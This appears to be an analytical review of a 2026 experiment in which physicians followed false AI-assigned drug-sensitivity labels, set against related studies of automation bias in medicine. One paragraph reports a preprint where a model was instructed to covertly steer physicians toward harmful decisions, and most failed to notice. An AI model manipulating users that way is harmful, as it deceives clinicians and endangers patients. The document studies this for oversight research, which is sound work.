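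In the earlier case, "lowly sensitive" meant a 40 per cent recovery rate with the drug. If both groups recover 20 per cent of the time without it, the AI's claim amounts to a 30-point difference in effectiveness (50 against 20). A physician who began 95 per cent sure that the AI was right and remembered every patient would be about 42 per cent sure after seeing 12 of 17 recover. A reasonable compromise would be to rate the drug about 13 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group (42 per cent of 30). A physician who began 99 per cent sure would still be 79 per cent sure, and should rate it about 24 points higher. The physicians' average gap was 18.5 points, which is between 13 and 24.

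The gap in Experiment 1 could come from sensible reasoning, but only if the physicians started out with great confidence in the AI. Confidence of 95 per cent seems hard to justify when they knew nothing about the system. A physician who expected a smaller difference, such as 70 against 60 per cent, would have less reason to abandon the label, but that expectation would not justify an 18.5-point gap in ratings of the drug either. Poor memory might be a better justification, because someone who remembers the recoveries only vaguely should give them less weight.

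We also don't know how people treat advice of unknown quality. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") reports an experiment on advice from an opaque algorithm and concludes that people may not treat such advice as if they knew how reliable it was. If so, the calculation above shows what a careful physician could have concluded, but it may have little to do with how the physicians reached their ratings.

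The reply is much stronger in Experiment 2, where the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover. When 70 per cent of patients recover without treatment, no drug can raise the recovery rate by more than 30 points, yet the average ratings were 68 and 47.

These ratings are still wrong if the question is read as asking about causal power (the share of patients cured among those who would otherwise have stayed ill). With a rating of 68, about 90 per cent of treated patients should have recovered, or 21 of the 23 in the "highly sensitive" group, but only about 16 did. As noted earlier, reading the question as asking about the plain recovery rate does not fit the lower rating for the other group.

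Trust in the AI is a weaker excuse for this error. The labels implied that the drug worked for some patients, but the instructions stated explicitly that nobody had yet proven it effective. Physicians therefore had a specific reason to keep an open mind about the drug, and they had plenty of patients to learn from.

Lack of effort is probably not the main explanation either, at least if physicians resemble the general public. In two other experiments in *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas and colleagues offered some participants a bonus of up to £2 on top of their £1 fee, less 2 pence for every point by which they overrated the useless drug. They announced the bonus just before the rating in one experiment and before the first patient in the other, and it made no detectable difference to the ratings in either. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought they were already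 judging the drug appropriately.

### Did anyone learn along the way?

People can learn how far to trust an AI if they find out whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's reported confidence to predict whether its answers were correct. They improved steadily, even when the researchers had reversed the signal so that high confidence meant lower accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only if they got explicit feedback on their answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

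The physicians' feedback was somewhere in between. They learned what happened to every patient but had to work out the AI's accuracy for themselves. This is harder than learning from an explicit "wrong" message, and closer to what doctors face in practice.

The article's session totals can't show how much the physicians worked out, but any learning would have had to come fairly late. Halfway through Experiment 1, the average physician had treated only about eight "lowly sensitive" patients and seen about six recover. In the example where "lowly sensitive" means a 40 per cent recovery rate, that result favours equal sensitivity by about 7 to 1, compared with 26 to 1 by the end. A cautious physician could reasonably have waited until they had seen most of the patients before deciding that the AI was wrong.

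The final ratings show that the physicians as a group had not fully learned that the labels were false, but they do not show whether the gap between the two groups would have closed after another 60 patients.

The order of each physician's decisions would help show whether physicians learned, especially because learning should look different in the two experiments. In Experiment 1, a physician who realized the labels were wrong should start giving the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients. In Experiment 2, a physician who realized the drug was useless should give it less often to everyone. If the difference between the groups stayed the same from the first patients to the last, that would be good evidence that physicians did not act on what they saw. Researchers could also check whether physicians stopped giving the drug to the "lowly sensitive" group after one or two early failures, and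 compare each physician's ratings with the recoveries that physician saw.

Drawing on earlier studies, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) similarly argues that research on AI advice in general should follow how people's reliance on an AI develops and allow for differences between individuals, because people adjust their expectations as they watch the system succeed and fail.

Vinas and colleagues did part of this in 2025, when they published a supplement showing the treatment rate over the course of the 60 patients. The 2026 article reports no such analysis, but its data are openly available. If the files record every decision in order, other researchers could do the analysis without recruiting new physicians.

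## What do the missing comparison groups leave unknown?

Everyone in Vinas and colleagues' 2026 experiments was a self-described physician who was told that an AI had produced the labels, received only false ones, and saw each label before deciding. Without comparison groups that differed in these ways, the experiments alone can't show whether physicians resist false labels better than other people, whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI, or how much the recoveries weakened the labels' influence. Other studies partly answer these questions.

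### Laypeople, and labels that did not come from an AI

The 2025 study by Vinas and colleagues covers two of these gaps at once. Its participants were not physicians, and its instructions did not mention an AI. Participants learned only that the patients fell into two groups by their expected sensitivity to the drug.

The first 2025 experiment had 99 internet users with an average age of 27.8, and the second had 170 psychology students with an average age of 18.6. Both used 60 patients and the same recovery rates as the physicians' experiments, so the drug worked in the first experiment and was useless in the second. The labels were "highly-sensitive" and "barely-sensitive" in the first experiment and the stronger "sensitive" and "non-sensitive" in the second.

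The researchers randomly gave each participant a tight or an ample drug budget. In the instructions, they warned participants with the tight budget that the money usually ran out, and told those with the ample budget that there was usually a surplus. Each dose used 1/60 of the tight budget but 1/600 of the ample one. Even the tight budget was enough to treat all 60 patients, so the shortage was only apparent.

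Vinas and colleagues expected people on a tight budget to save the drug for the supposedly sensitive patients. They expected people with an ample budget to treat both groups alike, discover that the labels were wrong and rate the drug equally for both.

Only part of this happened. When the drug worked, participants on a tight budget gave it much less often to "barely-sensitive" patients than to "highly-sensitive" ones, while those with an ample budget treated the two groups at similar rates. Participants on both budgets still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly-sensitive" group. When the drug was useless, participants on both budgets gave it more often to the "sensitive" patients and rated it higher for them, and both gaps were wider on the tight budget. The budget did not significantly affect how participants treated the supposedly sensitive group, or how they rated the drug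 for that group, in either experiment.

So people make these errors without an AI and without medical training. The published statistics also allow a rough comparison of how strongly the labels affected each group. The table uses the same effect size measure, *d*, as the physicians' results. Each 2025 value is the *t*-value divided by the square root of the number of participants.

| Effect of the label (*d*) | Treatment rate, working drug | Rating, working drug | Treatment rate, useless drug | Rating, useless drug |
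|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025, tight budget** | 1.87 | 1.45 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| **2025, ample budget** | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| **2026, physicians** | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

As far as the article reports, the physicians didn't have to worry about a budget, so the laypeople with an ample budget are the better match. With the working drug, the labels affected both groups' ratings almost equally. With the useless drug, the labels affected the physicians' ratings somewhat more, but a difference that size could easily be chance. These results give no sign that the labels influenced physicians less than laypeople.

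The clear difference is in how they used the working drug. The physicians gave it much more often to one group than to the other, while the laypeople with an ample budget nearly ignored the labels. (They did not ignore them completely. The difference in their treatment rates has a *p*-value of .155 after a correction for multiple comparisons, but about .04 without it.)

Several factors could have contributed to this difference, and the two studies provide no way to separate them. An AI's label may carry more authority than one of unknown origin. Physicians may also be more reluctant than laypeople to give an unproven drug to someone who will probably benefit little. The 2025 participants may have been unusually generous because the screen kept reminding them of their large budget and the instructions asked them to heal as many patients as possible. The physicians were also about ten years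 older on average, and the wording of the labels differed slightly.

In 2025, Vinas and colleagues called for a replication with healthcare professionals. They carried one out, but they also introduced the AI in that study, so it can't isolate the effect of profession. They write that physicians had "the same tendency" to rely on the AI as other people, but the people they compared them with had never been told about an AI.

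The 2025 article probably misprints one statistic. It gives *F* = 13.4 both for the label's overall effect on ratings in the first experiment and for the label's interaction with the budget. The follow-up tests are consistent with 13.4 for the interaction but imply about 115 for the overall effect, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### Patients without labels

Neither study included patients without labels, so it is impossible to tell whether "highly sensitive" raised the physicians' ratings, "lowly sensitive" lowered them, or both.

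*Thinking fast and biased* provides a hint. In these experiments by Blanco and colleagues, internet users gave a useless drug to unlabelled patients. When participants chose whom to treat, they rated the drug 66 on average. The physicians in Experiment 2 rated their useless drug 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for "lowly sensitive" ones. The 68 looks like the ordinary causal illusion, with no contribution from the AI, and the 47 looks like the same illusion reduced by the label. If so, the false "lowly sensitive" label brought physicians closer to the correct answer, which was 0. The comparison is loose, because there were only 30 unlabelled patients and they recovered more often (80 per cent of the time, against 70).

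Some studies of more realistic medical decisions do include cases without AI. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of respiratory failure. Predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline without AI. Because the researchers had that baseline, they could tell that the AI made clinicians less accurate than they would have been alone.

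*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) includes a similar baseline in a treatment experiment. Each physician decided how to manage four to six complex cases and saw AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. The advice came from a model that was good overall but weaker on complex cases. Depending on the group, physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers reasoned that a list would more likely contain something correct and leave physicians more room for their own judgment.

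### The same advice from a person

Vinas and colleagues list automation bias among the likely reasons people follow false labels. But a physician might have trusted a label from a senior colleague or a printed guideline just as much. If so, the problem would be deference to advice in general, and a warning about AI would address only part of it. The 2025 study can't settle this because its labels had no stated source.

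Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested the question directly in *Do as AI say*. In their study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received accurate advice in six cases and inaccurate advice in two.

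The stated source of the advice did not significantly affect how often either group reached the correct diagnosis, but the accuracy of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists performed about 40 per cent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38 per cent better. The study had no condition without advice, so it can't show how much of this gap came from accurate advice helping and how much from inaccurate advice misleading.

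The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. The 2026 physicians' stated opinions of the AI were also a poor guide to how they used its advice, since those who called it reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more than those who called it unreliable.

Gaube and colleagues also reported results for individuals, which the 2026 article does not. Of the two cases with inaccurate advice, about 28 per cent of the radiologists got both wrong, and about the same share got both right. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42 per cent got both wrong and 17 per cent got both right. Two cases are too few to classify anyone as gullible or critical, but doctors clearly differed greatly in ways the averages don't show.

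The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a more recent randomised study that supports the same conclusion. Internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they thought the advice came from.

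Together, these results make it doubtful that the physicians followed the sensitivity labels mainly because an AI had supposedly produced them, but attributing the labels to an AI may still have had some effect. In the X-ray study, the internal and emergency medicine physicians were slightly more accurate when they thought the advice was human, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .081). Doctors can also check a diagnosis against the X-ray, whereas the sensitivity labels came with nothing to check them against. Physicians might care more about the source of advice when they have no other way to judge it.

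### When the AI is right

A group with correct labels would show how much physicians learned from the recoveries. In Experiment 1, where the labels were false, physicians rated the drug 18.5 points higher for "highly sensitive" patients than for the others. Suppose another group had seen correct labels, with the drug adding 50 percentage points to the recovery rate of "highly sensitive" patients and only 20 to that of the others. If the gap in their ratings had also been 18.5 points, physicians would have given the same answer whether the recoveries supported the AI or contradicted it, which would be strong evidence that they had learned nothing about the labels. If the gap had been 35 points, the recoveries must have made a difference, and the physicians with false labels had probably corrected some of the AI's error.

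Vinas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not studied a correct classification that participants could confirm during the task, and called this an important gap. The 2026 article does not fill this gap or list it among the study's limitations.

Several trials have compared correct and incorrect AI advice in diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. *NEJM AI* published the trial in April 2026, according to Ashoo's *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026). The participants were 44 registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted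 errors in three of the six suggestions.

Bihorac cites a case from the trial's supplement about a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and supported this with a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

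About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The results were:

| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| **Top-choice diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of the wrong advice because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the reasoning score in them was about 23 points lower.

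Everyone in the trial had taken the training course, so, as Bihorac points out, nobody can tell how much it helped. Ashoo nevertheless writes that the investigators found that training made no difference to automation bias. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians with flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done alone.

An October 2026 preprint by Barrit and colleagues, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, has a much larger sample than the July study and a far more hostile AI. In it, 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries made diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases from their field. Each physician unknowingly used two versions of the same model. The researchers instructed one to steer physicians towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Experts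 had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Helpful version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful decisions** | 2% | 49% |
| **Correct decisions** | 83% | 25% |
| **Physicians who made at least one harmful decision** | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. This was a severe test because the model pursued a harmful goal in conversation, while the sensitivity labels were only text on the screen. The percentages are not an estimate of what an honest but mistaken AI would do.

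Experience helped more in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from about 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists could use their experience because they had the image in front of them, but experience would have been much less useful with an invented disease and identical-looking patients. Vinas and colleagues recorded how long their participants had practised but do not report whether it made a difference.

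Physicians don't automatically follow AI, though. The introduction to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model did better on its own. At least some of those physicians must have failed to use good advice. The introduction also describes a trial of treatment decisions in which the model did help, but physicians using it did no better than the model alone. Training physicians to distrust all AI advice could therefore harm patients when the AI is right.

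### An AI described as experimental

Vinas and colleagues think the physicians might well have taken the recoveries more seriously if the instructions had called the AI experimental or "under construction". They say explanations and the number of categories might also change how people respond. But they still find it worrying that the physicians, whatever they had assumed about the AI, did not use the recoveries.

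A warning may well help, but there are two reasons not to expect too much from it. First, physicians' trust in this AI was not linked to their treatment decisions, although they rated its reliability only at the end and a warning would come at the beginning. Second, the physicians received a similar warning about the drug. The instructions called it unproven, but in Experiment 2 most physicians still concluded that it worked for the "highly sensitive" patients. They might have rated it even higher without the warning, but there was no unwarned group to compare them with.

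Explanations may not reliably help either. According to Bihorac, in Jabbour and colleagues' study of respiratory failure, clinicians who also saw which areas of the chest X-ray the biased model had used recovered little of their lost accuracy.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some systems ask users for their own opinion before showing the AI's advice. Vinas and colleagues cite Agudo and colleagues (2024) for a discussion of this approach and as evidence that people do not correct an AI's mistakes enough.

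The physicians had no basis for an opinion about an individual patient, but after 20 or 30 patients they could have formed one about the drug. Requiring them to choose whether to give the drug before they saw each patient's label, and to keep to that choice, would also have separated two explanations of their ratings. The label could not have affected their choices, so both groups would have received the drug equally often on average. If physicians had still rated it higher for "highly sensitive" patients, the label must have influenced their ratings directly. If the difference in ratings had disappeared, the unequal doses would have been its likely cause in the actual study.

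Forming an opinion before consulting an AI has become common advice for clinicians. Bihorac cites a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which Brode recommends that doctors do this and that developers build the step into their software. So far there is little evidence that it helps.

In a trial by Everett and colleagues, as Bihorac describes it, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent on their reasoning, and those who gave their own first averaged 82 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, but 3 per cent of the time when it went first. An AI that has seen a doctor's diagnoses may therefore repeat them instead of giving an independent second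 opinion. The sensitivity labels were fixed in advance, so the physicians' answers could not have influenced them.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes how Schlicker and colleagues tested the order of judgment and advice with an AI that gradually became less reliable. Their 48 physicians classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. One group saw the AI's recommendation immediately. The other group first listened to the recording, classified it and stated how confident they were, then saw the recommendation, could listen again as often as they liked and gave a final answer. Participants also rated their trust in the system after every fifth recording. According to Bihorac, recording their own judgment first did not improve physicians' overall accuracy.

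An initial answer is useful to researchers even if it doesn't help the doctor, because it shows who changed their mind. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, for example, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, asked about triage, risk and treatment, and then let them reconsider after reading advice from GPT-4. Nobody knows what any physician shown the sensitivity labels would have decided without them.

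### How far the results carry over to clinics

The diagnostic trials are closer to medical practice than the sensitivity task, because their participants were given X-rays, heart sounds or case histories and could use their training. Physicians in those trials still often followed wrong advice, so the lack of medical information in the 2026 experiments is unlikely to be the only reason doctors fail to correct an AI.

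Doctors can miss many errors even when they are looking at the relevant material. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8 per cent of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

But the diagnostic trials test a different skill. In those trials, the evidence that the AI is wrong is in the case itself, such as a shadow on an X-ray or an antibody in a blood test, so a good doctor can spot the error in a single patient. The physicians in the 2026 experiments could find the error only by comparing the outcomes of many patients. The diagnostic trials do not appear to have given participants a long series of outcomes, so they can neither confirm nor refute the finding that physicians learn too little from such a series.

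The first skill would be easier to use in a hospital, where doctors can look for more evidence about a patient, but the second would be harder. Few doctors see 60 patients with the same rare disease, and those who do rarely learn each result within seconds. Real patients also differ in age, other illnesses and other treatments, and any of these differences can hide that two groups respond equally well to a drug. If physicians struggle to learn from outcomes in such a simplified task, they may well struggle more on a ward, where they would have to rely on other checks or on someone else to analyse the outcomes.

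Vinas and colleagues write that their materials may be too artificial and simple to support strong generalisations, and that the results may depend on the task. They advise caution in applying the findings to real decisions until researchers have run more realistic studies in healthcare.
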